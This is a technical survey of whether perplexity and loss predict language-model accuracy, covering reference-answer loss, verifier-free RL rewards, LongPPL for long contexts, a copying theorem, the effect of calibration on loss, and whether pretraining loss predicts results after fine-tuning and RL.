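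Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error of more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy in one step from parameters and tokens. But the two studies extrapolated over very different ranges. The Apple models to be predicted were trained with at most 6.7 times as much compute as the models used for fitting. Bhagia and colleagues' two target models used about 80 and 200 times as much as their largest ladder model. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance, which contain little information about the curve. Their result is a good reason to try the direct formula for a modest increase in scale, but it doesn't show that the formula would work for increases as large as those Bhagia and colleagues tested.

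### Several correct answers and one reference

Outside multiple-choice tests, a question usually has many acceptable answers, and a model's probability is split among them. If the answer to a problem is one half and the reference is "1/2", a model that writes "0.5" 90% of the time and "1/2" 5% of the time is right 95% of the time, but its loss on the reference is 4.3 bits. Another model that writes "1/2" 40% of the time, "0.5" 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise is right only half the time, but its loss is lower, at 1.3 bits.

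*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* proves that no improved formula can remove this effect without giving up a basic property of the loss, which is that only a model that matches the true distribution of answers gets the lowest possible average loss. Suppose two models are right equally often but divide their probability differently between "1/2" and "0.5", and one of them matches the true distribution. Any measure with this property must give that model the better score, but a measure that depends only on how often a model is right would score them equally.

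For longer answers, the reference is one solution among a vast number, so it is surprising that its probability predicts success at all. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this with Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They sampled solutions to 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems, and related pass@k to the average likelihood G of the reference solutions:

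−ln(pass@k) = ξ + K × (−ln G)^κ

The constants ξ, K and κ depend on k. The formula fitted GSM8K well, and its constants barely changed even when it was fitted to models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest one. On MATH, the exponent was stable over only about a 100-fold range of compute. Forecasts of the largest model's results based on the reference likelihood were about as accurate as those based on compute or on parameters and tokens together, and slightly less accurate for large k.

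Schaeffer and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why loss on a reference answer can predict accuracy. One possibility is that models from the same family, trained on the same data, assign high probability to similar wordings. The reference answer's probability would then be a fairly constant share of the total probability of all correct solutions, so a model that gives the reference more probability would also give more to the others. This would not hold across models that tend to word their solutions differently.

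Evidence from mixed groups of models fits this explanation. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Stronger models wrote the reference solutions. rBridge, a weighted version of reference-answer loss, had an average rank correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, no better than the 0.36 for loss on ordinary web pages. A combination of 80 statistics computed from the same reference solutions, such as how often the next token was among the model's five most probable, reached 0.81. Part of this advantage comes from fitting the combination to scores on other benchmarks. The best single statistic, also chosen using other benchmarks, reached 0.54. Reference solutions therefore seem to contain information about ability that their average loss does not capture.

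Loss can be uninformative even when the models are closely related. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* reports results for one network trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte on the problems with their reference answers and the models' scores was −0.30 on GSM8K, −0.28 on HumanEval and −0.22 on MBPP. Models with lower bits per byte tended to score higher, as one would hope, but the relationships are weak. This is partly due to noise, since scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs.

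### Following a correct solution and finding one

When a program measures the loss on a reference solution, the model predicts each token given all the correct earlier steps, including steps it might not have written itself. For example, a proof might depend on an unusual first step, to which a model gives a probability of 0.1%, followed by 200 tokens of routine algebra. If the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 95%, its total loss is 17.2 nats. If further training raises this to 99% but leaves the first step's probability unchanged, the loss falls by almost half, to 8.9 nats, but the model still finds the first step only once in a thousand attempts.

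The loss also doesn't measure what a model does after it departs from the reference. Two models may each reproduce a given solution 1% of the time and so have the same loss on it. If one of them switches to another approach after making a mistake, it may solve the problem in most attempts, while the other fails in nearly all of them.

Reference solutions are useful for scoring very small models, which can predict tokens in solutions they could not produce themselves. Patel and colleagues used models with as few as 4 million parameters to rank the 25 DataDecide corpora by how well models with 1 billion parameters would do on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how often each token of a worked solution was among the small model's five most probable, with more weight on common tokens. This method ranked more than 85% of the pairs of corpora correctly with about 1/100,000 of the computing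 power needed to train a larger model. Ranking the corpora by the small models' own benchmark scores needed about 10,000 times more computing power to be as accurate.

### The probability of the reference as a reward

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks usually needs a program to check answers. Such programs work well for numbers but poorly for free-text answers, which are common for questions in chemistry and law. Two methods from 2025 use the probability of a reference answer instead.

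Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced the VeriFree training method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. The model writes its reasoning, and the program replaces the model's answer with the reference answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it. That probability is the reward for the reasoning. Training also raises the probability of the reference answer directly, giving more weight to cases where the reasoning already makes that answer likely.

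If only one wording is acceptable, this reward equals the average score a checker would give the model's answers. For example, if the model's reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 0.3, an exact-match checker would accept 30% of sampled answers on average. VeriFree assigns 0.3 directly, without the randomness of sampling an answer. It also avoids two of the problems with reference solutions, because the model works from its own reasoning and needs no reference steps. Zhou and colleagues report that VeriFree matched or outperformed training with a checker on several benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which consist of difficult exam and science questions.

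Competing wordings remain a problem, because reasoning that leads the model to write "0.5" gets almost no reward if the reference is "1/2". The problem grows with the length of the answer. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues reduce it by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, so that one unexpected word no longer brings the reward close to zero. They also subtract the average probability that the reference gets without any reasoning, so that easily guessed answers don't get a high reward. They report scores more than 7 points above VeriFree's on TheoremQA and Minerva, two benchmarks of mathematical and scientific problems.

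Averaging token probabilities can mislead when a single token decides whether the answer is correct. If the model is certain of the first two tokens of a three-token number but gives the correct last token a probability of only 1%, the average is 0.67, although the model will almost always write the wrong number. RL would also put far more optimization pressure on this measure than forecasting does, because RL trains the model to increase it. Schaeffer and colleagues list as an open question whether reference likelihood would still predict success under that pressure.

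## How averaging and confidence separate perplexity from accuracy

Perplexity can diverge from accuracy because of two features of its formula. It gives every token the same weight, although a task may depend on a single one. It also depends on how much probability the model gives the right token, whereas accuracy usually depends only on whether the model ranks that token first. A more suitable test text reduces the first problem but not the second.

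### One decisive token in a long text

Suppose a 1,000-token medical note contains one token that matters, the number in a dose. If the model's probability for that token falls from 0.9 to 0.01, its loss on the token rises by ln(0.9 / 0.01) = 4.5 nats. The average loss over the note rises by only 0.0045 nats, so perplexity goes up by about 0.45%, for example from 10 to 10.045. Lowering the probability of every token in the note by 0.45% of its value would raise perplexity by the same amount, but nobody would notice the change in the model's output.

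The same error raises perplexity more in a shorter text, because perplexity averages over tokens. In a ten-token answer, it would raise perplexity by 57%. The KL divergence of a whole answer is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer does not reduce the error's contribution.

### Perplexity on long documents

This problem became important when developers began extending the context windows of existing models from a few thousand tokens to 100,000 or more. Many cited low perplexity on long texts as evidence that the extension worked. *Giraffe* (2023) reported that perplexity rises sharply once a text is too long for a model to process at all, but that below that length, perplexity is less sensitive than a retrieval test to how well the model uses its context.

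*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares three models with long context windows. It measures loss on 50 books, in blocks of 76,000 tokens. One task was to find the name of a person's cat in a list of 3,200 people and cats. The paper labels its results perplexity, but its formula gives the average loss in nats, so the table shows both loss and perplexity.

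| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Questions about stories (F1) | Finding the cat's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN-7B-128K | 1.878 | 6.5 | 16.8 | 6.5% |
| LongLoRA-7B-100K | 2.002 | 7.4 | 18.4 | 48.5% |
| Yi-6B-200K | 2.069 | 7.9 | 14.5 | 38.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, seeing only the last 4,000 tokens | 1.935 | 6.9 | – | – |

YaRN had the lowest perplexity but almost always failed to find the name. It scored 42 points below LongLoRA over 200 retrieval trials, a gap too large to be due to chance. Yi has its own tokenizer, so its loss per token is hard to compare with that of the other models.

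The last row suggests this happens because nearby text is enough to predict most words in a book. Llama 2 could use only the last 4,000 tokens, yet it predicted the books better than two of the models that could use up to 76,000. Its sliding window gave it a slight advantage, because the other models had little context at the start of each block, but this affected only about 5% of their tokens.

Three models are too few to establish a general relationship, but the study shows that a model can have low perplexity on a long text without being able to find a fact in it.

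### LongPPL

In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on LongEval, a benchmark in which a model must find the number recorded on a particular line of a long list. Most of the expected response repeats the wording of the question, and the model needs the list only for the number. With two models and prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the response had almost no relation to it.

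Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues needed another way to find the tokens that depend on distant text. Their measure, LongPPL, works as follows:

1. A reference model that is good at using long contexts computes the log-probability of each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only about the last 4,096 tokens.
2. The program keeps a token if the full text raises its log-probability by more than 2 nats, which makes it at least 7.4 times as probable.
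3. It discards a token if its log-probability with the full text is still below −2, a probability of about 13.5%. Such tokens are hard to predict with any context.
4. It computes the perplexity of the model under test on the remaining key tokens, giving that model the full text.

Suppose a report names an official on its first page and again 20,000 tokens later. If the reference model gives the second mention a probability of 2% with the short context and 60% with the full context, that mention counts. A word that goes from 40% to 42% does not count because the distant text barely helps, and a word that goes from 0.1% to 5% does not count because it remains improbable.

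On LongEval, the first condition alone separated answer tokens from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and both conditions together reached 98.2%. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens met the first condition. Fang and colleagues then measured the correlation between models' perplexity on these reports and their benchmark scores. A correlation of −1 would be ideal, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

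| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, with more weight on those that distant text helps | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

LongBench contains varied tasks such as summarisation and question answering, and RULER consists mostly of artificial retrieval tasks. The table uses a reference model with 72 billion parameters, but one with 8 billion worked at least as well. With other thresholds for choosing tokens, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.97.

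The reference model must be separate from the model under test. If the model under test were also used to choose the key tokens, the third step would guarantee that each token had a probability of at least 13.5% under that model, so even a poor model would get a good value. Fang and colleagues confirmed that this version does not distinguish good models from bad ones.

They also tested the importance of key tokens by fine-tuning several models on long texts and giving each token up to five times the usual weight, depending on how much the distant text helped to predict it. LongEval accuracy was at least as high as with ordinary training in all 15 comparisons, and in the best case it rose from 24% to 46%. The scores are all even percentages, which suggests that the test had only 50 questions, so the size of any single gain is uncertain. The consistency of the results across comparisons is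 better evidence that these tokens matter.

### When ordinary perplexity is enough for long texts

The models in such comparisons often differ in their training data and tokenizers, which also affect perplexity. In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) removed these differences by changing only the method of extending the context from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They started from the same Llama 2 model each time and used the same billion tokens wherever a method needed further training.

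Ordinary perplexity now correlated strongly with results on long-context tasks, at least for fine-tuned models that could attend to the whole text. It was less reliable for some methods that save computation by attending to only part of the text. This fits the averaging explanation. If all the models start equally good at predicting ordinary words, their perplexities differ mainly because of how well they use distant text. A method that ignores some of that text can still predict most words well.

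*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) concludes from these two studies that perplexity is a useful indicator of long-context ability. But later work shows that training models on the same data is not enough to ensure this. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with the same data and tokenizer. The models differed in architectural details, such as whether most layers could attend only to the last 4,096 tokens (a sliding window). Each model trained first on 140 billion tokens with a short context, then on 10 billion tokens with a 64,000-token context.

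Their scores on HELMET, a benchmark of retrieval, question answering and other long-context tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The following table shows how much of this variation each measure accounted for.

| Measure | Share of the variation in HELMET scores |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of long-context training | 6% |
| Reference-answer loss on short benchmarks, before long-context training | 17% |
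| Loss at the end of short-context training | 29% |
| Perplexity on WikiText, before long-context training | 39% |

WikiText was the best predictor among the 11 test corpora, so its figure is partly due to chance. LongPPL did much better. The values that Bertsch and colleagues list for the 26 models give a correlation of −0.81 between LongPPL and HELMET, which corresponds to 65% of the variation.

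These results show limits to the rule that models with the same training data and equal loss have equal abilities. Lourie and colleagues tested that rule mainly on short multiple-choice questions, where these architectural details make little difference.

LongPPL also has a bias, against models with sliding windows. All 15 models with sliding windows had a LongPPL above 4.2, and all 11 without them were below 3.9. Yet one of the sliding-window models scored 53.7 on HELMET, almost 11 points more than the weakest model without a sliding window. This may be because LongPPL normally selects tokens that depend on text more than 4,096 tokens back, just beyond the reach of the sliding-window layers. Within each group, the correlation between LongPPL and HELMET is weaker, at about −0.78 with sliding windows and −0.62 without.

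Researchers already use LongPPL to plan training. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law for its logarithm, with separate terms for model size, short-context training and long-context training. The law predicted this value for larger models with an average error below 2%. They then trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of long text. LongPPL kept falling, and RULER scores rose overall. This agreement is weak evidence for LongPPL, because any quantity that improves steadily during training would also track RULER scores within a single run.

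LongPPL also needs long documents. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes texts with fewer than 10 key tokens because such texts sometimes produced extremely large values. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing short reasoning chains, and found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

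Distant text helps a model predict many tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context usually made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict. Ordinary perplexity reflects these gains, but many of them are probably small, such as those from knowing a document's subject, and a model can make them without being able to find a particular fact.

### Which tokens account for a difference in perplexity

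Averaging also hides which tokens account for a difference in perplexity. Linguists often test models with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A lower perplexity for the correct sentence doesn't necessarily mean that the model has recognised the error, because the difference is summed over all the tokens and most of it could come from tokens unrelated to the error.

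Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, examined perplexity token by token in four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each pair of sentences, one prompt contained both with a correct description of each, for example calling one ambiguous and the other its unambiguous counterpart. A second prompt swapped the sentences, so the descriptions were wrong. A model was right if its perplexity was lower on the correct prompt. The researchers calculated what share of the difference in perplexity came from the pivotal tokens, the words that distinguish the two sentences.

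Suppose the perplexity of the pivotal tokens differs by 3 between the prompts, and the absolute differences for all other tokens add up to 2. The pivotal tokens then account for 60% of the total absolute difference.

| Task | Share of the difference from pivotal tokens |
|---|---|
| Finding a real word among nonsense words (a check of the method) | Most of it |
| Recognising ambiguity | The largest share among the main tasks, sometimes all of it |
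| Agreement of pronouns, as in the example above | At most 50% |
| Choosing a living thing where the verb needs one | At most 50% |
| Stereotypes about social groups | Up to 50% |

Across the main tasks, accuracy was unrelated to this share. For example, the models could be highly accurate on pronoun agreement even though the pronouns accounted for at most half of the difference. In some tasks, full stops contributed noticeably to the difference.

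A share below 100% does not prove that a model is right for the wrong reason. An unexpected word changes what is likely to come next, so a model that has recognised the error should also give different probabilities to the words after it. Prins and colleagues add that a stereotype may depend on the meaning of the whole sentence, in which case no single word should account for the difference. Their results still justify checking individual tokens before concluding what a model has recognised.

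### The copying theorem

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that averaging can hide an error almost completely in a long enough text. They used a task with an obvious right answer, in which the model receives a string of 0s and 1s, followed by a stop symbol, and must copy the string.

The proof relies on a continuity theorem from Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. It applies to transformers that read from left to right. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for any two prompts of the same length with the same last token,

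share of tokens that differ ≤ δ ⟹ each next-token probability differs by at most ε

The value of δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on the length of the prompt. A single changed token therefore has less influence as the prompt grows, because attention computes a weighted average over the tokens so far. If the quantities that determine the weights stay within fixed limits, no token's weight can exceed a fixed multiple of another's, so one token among n contributes at most a constant divided by n. The proof is hardest for changes near the beginning, where one token is a large share of the text read so far.

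The copying theorem makes four assumptions:

- The model's position encodings, which represent where each token stands, remain within fixed limits however long the text is. This is true of the rotary encodings in most current models.
- There is an infinite string α whose beginning the model copies correctly at every length. It always gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2 + ε, for some fixed ε.
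- The program always outputs the most probable bit.
- Probabilities never fall below some tiny minimum, so that the loss on one token cannot be infinite.

The proof then takes four steps:

1. Take the first N bits of α and flip one of them. Call the result β.
2. If N is large enough, the flipped bit is less than a share δ of the prompt, so each of the model's probabilities changes by at most ε.
3. The model gave every bit of α a probability above 1/2 + ε, so it still gives those bits more than 1/2. It therefore outputs α when asked to copy β and gets the flipped bit wrong.
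4. The loss on the flipped bit may be large, but dividing it by N makes it negligible. The loss on the other bits is almost the same as before, so the average loss on β approaches the average loss on α.

If the model copies α with complete certainty, the average loss on β approaches zero as N grows, even though the model never copies β correctly. Suppose instead that a model gives each bit of a 1,000-bit string α a probability of 99% and behaves the same way when it receives β. Its average loss is 0.010 nats on α and 0.015 on β, so its perplexity is 1.010 when it succeeds and 1.015 when it fails.

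The theorem uses the loss on each bit given the bits the model has already output, whereas held-out loss uses the correct preceding text. This makes little difference to the conclusion. If the context were the correct text, the bit after the flipped one could also have a large loss, but its effect on the average would vanish too.

Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They compared strings of zeros with the same strings ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probabilities and average losses for the two became more alike, while the probability of correctly copying the final 1 fell sharply. Gemma's results followed the expected trend but were noisy because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

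Pasten and colleagues looked for the same insensitivity in other models. They gave each model a string of 190 zeros and then changed one at random. None of the models predicted a different next token in any of 100 trials. Changes near the end of the string had the most effect, and changes near the beginning had almost none. In a more practical test, the models saw two versions of each Python function, differing by one token, and judged whether each version contained a syntax error. Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer for 21% of the functions, while Microsoft's phi-4 never did. The theorem could explain this, but a model that cannot recognise syntax errors would also give the same answer twice.

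The theorem proves that failures exist, not that they are common. It gives no value of δ for a real model, so the necessary length could far exceed that of any practical prompt. It also covers only strings very similar to one the model copies confidently at every length. Pasten and colleagues describe two possible ways around it. One is to sharpen attention as the text gets longer, which increased sensitivity in their tests. The other is to let the model write out a chain of reasoning that grows with the length of the prompt.

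Whether a model with low perplexity has failed also depends on the definition of success. A model that gets 999 of 1,000 bits right is 99.9% accurate per bit, and a perplexity of 1.015 is a fair description of that performance. The perplexity is misleading only if a single error makes the whole output useless, as it can in a program or a proof.

### Confidence and accuracy

Small chances of error accumulate over a long output, so a model must be very confident in each token to avoid mistakes. But high confidence raises perplexity whenever the model is wrong, even if the output is a single token.

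Veličković and colleagues analyse it with a simple model of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model always gives its preferred answer the same probability c, and this answer is right for a share a of the questions. If the preferred answer is right, the loss is −ln c. If it is wrong, the right answer has the remaining probability, so the loss is −ln(1 − c). The average is

loss = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

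| Model | Accuracy (a) | Confidence (c) | Loss | Lowest loss possible at this accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.70 | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| B | 85% | 0.99 | 0.699 | 0.423 |
| C | 85% | 0.85 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Model B is right more often than model A but has a higher loss. Its loss is slightly above 0.693, the loss of a model that always gives both answers a probability of 50%. At a confidence of 0.99, model B would need an accuracy of 88.8% to match model A's loss. The required accuracy approaches 100% as confidence approaches 1.

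Conversely, an underconfident model's loss can fall while its accuracy drops. At an accuracy of 80% and a confidence of 0.6, the loss is 0.592. If further training raises the confidence to 0.75 but lowers the accuracy to 75%, the loss falls to 0.562. A developer who looked only at perplexity would prefer the less accurate version.

The last column of the table shows that calibration causes both reversals. For a given accuracy, the loss is lowest if confidence equals accuracy, as in model C. The excess over this minimum is the KL divergence between how often the model is right and how often its probabilities imply it should be. This excess is 0.026 nats for model A and 0.276 for model B. Among perfectly calibrated models of this kind, the more accurate one always has the lower loss.

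The logarithm penalises overconfidence, so model B's higher loss is appropriate for some uses. Someone who relies on its probabilities would expect one error in 100 answers but get 15. Model A may therefore be the better choice when the probabilities are used to decide which answers a person checks. For a program that takes only the preferred answer, model B is better and perplexity is the wrong measure.

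Developers can often correct uniform overconfidence by adjusting the temperature, which in this simple case would turn model B into model C. Perplexity would change with little or no effect on accuracy, as in the speech recognition experiments of Zeineldeen and colleagues. Comparing perplexities would therefore be fairer after adjusting each model's temperature on separate data, especially for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can cause overconfidence.

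Real models are not equally confident about every question. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time, with a confidence of 0.99 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong. Its loss is 0.146, far below that of any model in the table. The formula also covers only two possible answers, whereas a language model divides its probability among many thousands of tokens. The formula therefore shows how a reversal can happen, but it can't predict how often reversals occur.

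### The parity experiment

To see whether such reversals occur in training, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute parity, or whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. Parity is simple to define but hard for transformers, since changing any single bit reverses the answer. The researchers trained the model on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. They tested each checkpoint on new strings of the lengths seen in training and on strings of 128 bits.

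On familiar lengths, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss were nearly always more accurate. On the 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive. The most accurate checkpoint there was one of the most confident and had one of the highest losses.

The formula for yes-or-no questions helps explain the change. If a model can only guess on long strings, its accuracy is about 50% whatever its confidence, but its loss is 0.69 at a confidence of 0.5 and 2.31 at a confidence of 0.99. As training on short strings makes the model more confident, its loss on long strings rises even if its accuracy there stays the same. Small differences in accuracy between checkpoints can then make the correlation positive or negative.

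The experiment shows that a strong correlation on familiar data can disappear under distribution shift. It does not show that loss usually ranks large language models wrongly on unfamiliar text, because it tested one small network on a task the researchers chose because transformers find it difficult, and the network's successive checkpoints are not independent. Adjusting the temperature on short strings would not have solved the problem, because high confidence was justified on those strings but not on the longer ones.

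## Whether loss predicts results after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a pretrained model further with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning (RL) or both before releasing it. Putting every candidate through these stages to see which produces the best finished model is expensive, so they would like to pick the pretrained model with the lowest loss and continue with that one.

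### Fifty variants of one model

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model. They trained each variant on 100 billion tokens, changing the training objective, learning rate, mixture of sources or document length. They then fine-tuned all the variants on three kinds of task. For each of the 1,225 pairs of variants, they checked whether a measure taken before fine-tuning predicted which variant did better afterwards.

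| Measure | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with a retrieved document | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Span-corruption perplexity | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on retrieval questions with five examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Span corruption hides short stretches of text, here about 15% of the tokens, and the model must fill them in. Ordinary perplexity was worse than random guessing at predicting which of two variants would score higher after fine-tuning. Always choosing the variant with the higher ordinary perplexity would have been right 62% to 67% of the time, about as often as choosing by span-corruption perplexity. Noise can't explain this, because ordinary perplexity did worst on the pairs whose fine-tuned scores differed most.

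Zeng and colleagues list the results of every variant, and these show the same reversal within each training objective. Differences between objectives could otherwise have explained it, because half the variants spent some or all of their training on span corruption. This tends to help fine-tuning but worsens ordinary perplexity, since it leaves less practice at predicting the next token. In the following table, the first number in each pair is for the lowest learning rate and the second is for the highest, which was ten times as large. All 14 variants used the same mixture of sources.

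| Training objective | Ordinary perplexity | Commonsense score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 2.53 / 2.58 | 70 / 71 |
| Next token after a given opening | 2.54 / 2.62 | 70 / 74 |
| Span corruption | 2.65 / 3.27 | 74 / 75 |
| Span corruption and next token | 2.53 / 2.62 | 70 / 73 |
| UL2 (several kinds of span corruption, and next token after an opening) | 2.54 / 2.67 | 73 / 75 |
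| UL2R (two kinds of span corruption) | 2.59 / 2.64 | 69 / 74 |
| UL2R and next token | 2.53 / 2.60 | 70 / 74 |

The higher learning rate gave a worse perplexity but a better score in all seven rows. In pairs of variants that differed only in learning rate, the one with lower perplexity did better on commonsense tasks less than a fifth of the time. The mixture of objectives therefore explains only part of why perplexity failed to predict scores.

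Much of the success of span-corruption perplexity may come from detecting which variants had been trained on span corruption. All 25 of those variants had a value of 8 or less on this measure, and all the others had 9 or more.

Zeng and colleagues do not explain the effect of the learning rate. High learning rates may lead to flatter minima, which Liu and colleagues linked to better results on new tasks. A low learning rate may also change the model too little for it to benefit from the extra text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the learning rate hardly affects the relation between loss and benchmark results, but they did not fine-tune their models before testing them.

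The choice of test text also made perplexity a worse predictor of task scores. Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on the Pile, which includes code and scientific papers. A next-token variant trained only on general web pages had a perplexity of 2.75, compared with 2.54 for the variant trained on the full mixture, but it scored slightly higher on commonsense tasks.

The differences in loss were also small, with all but two of the perplexities between 2.5 and 2.8, a range of about 0.1 nats in loss. The experiment shows that, among models of the same size, one with slightly lower loss can do worse after fine-tuning. It provides little evidence about models whose losses are far apart, and Zeng and colleagues note that lower perplexity usually goes with better fine-tuned results as models get larger.

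### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

Training on more text normally lowers the loss, but it can also make a model easier to damage during fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with many published training checkpoints. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving on every benchmark until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on assistant conversations, however, the final checkpoint scored up to 3 percentage points lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2 points lower on the ARC science questions. Its results only matched those of a checkpoint trained on half as much text.

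The researchers had tuned the learning rate for fine-tuning each checkpoint, so poorly chosen settings are an unlikely cause. But all the checkpoints came from one pretraining run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so they differed in pretraining learning rate as well as in the amount of training text.

To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. They first added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. Suppose the noise raises a model's perplexity from 20 to 21 after a short pretraining run, and from 18 to 22 after a long one. The model with the longer training then ends up worse, although it was better before the noise was added.

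Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect as noise. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but also limited how much the model learned from the new examples. Even with the learning rate tuned for the new task, very long pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on web text for four of six fine-tuning datasets, and on the fine-tuning task itself for two of the six.

A simplified linear network shows why sensitivity can grow. Such a network learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let σₙ be the strength of the nth feature, d the number of dimensions and γ² the variance of the noise in each weight. Learning the nth feature changes the loss after noise by at least

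(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

Learning the new feature lowers the loss without noise by σₙ², but it also adds another direction in which noise can raise the loss. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning them raises the loss after noise is added, even though it still lowers the loss without noise.

Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because these models were trained on less text relative to their size. OLMo-1B's performance began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger models had reached only about 430. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, so the question matters for models that developers use, but the experiments do not show where the decline would begin for a model of that size.

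### Chess models and reinforcement learning

The best evidence that models with lower pretraining loss perform better after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. They then fine-tuned models on written-out lines of possible play, followed by the solution to a chess puzzle. Finally, they used RL that rewarded a model only if every move in its solution was correct. They ran RL on four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, and tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

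For each combination, they fitted a line to the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt:

pass@1 = R + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

C is the computing power used for RL, R is the fitted score at a reference amount C₀, and B is the gain from ten times as much RL. Models with lower loss on held-out human games almost always had a higher R, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at the smallest C₀ and −0.99 at the largest. Loss predicted scores after SFT alone less accurately. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL, with a correlation of 0.84 between B and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

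The results were less clear for pass@16. RL barely changed it in the larger models and sometimes lowered it, while more pretraining often raised it. The relation for B also did not hold on easy puzzles, where strong models had little room to improve.

Shen and colleagues repeated the test in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion pretraining tokens and gave each the same SFT and RL. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL. This is weaker evidence than the chess result because all the checkpoints came from one run, so the number of pretraining tokens would have predicted the scores about as well.

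### What the base model can already solve

A direct way to judge how well a model will do after RL is to sample many answers beforehand, since RL can reinforce only correct answers that the model sometimes produces. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to checkpoints saved during training. Even at the 4-billion-token checkpoint, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k (the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k samples) before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, both on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

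This relation is between a model's level before RL and its level after, so it does not show that better models gain more. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text scored higher than the smaller one both before and after RL, but its gain was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL teaches a model to use different strategies for different kinds of problem, and that diverse pretraining data supplies those strategies.

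The prediction is less reliable for very early checkpoints. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL sometimes failed to improve the model, depending on the random seed. Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked.

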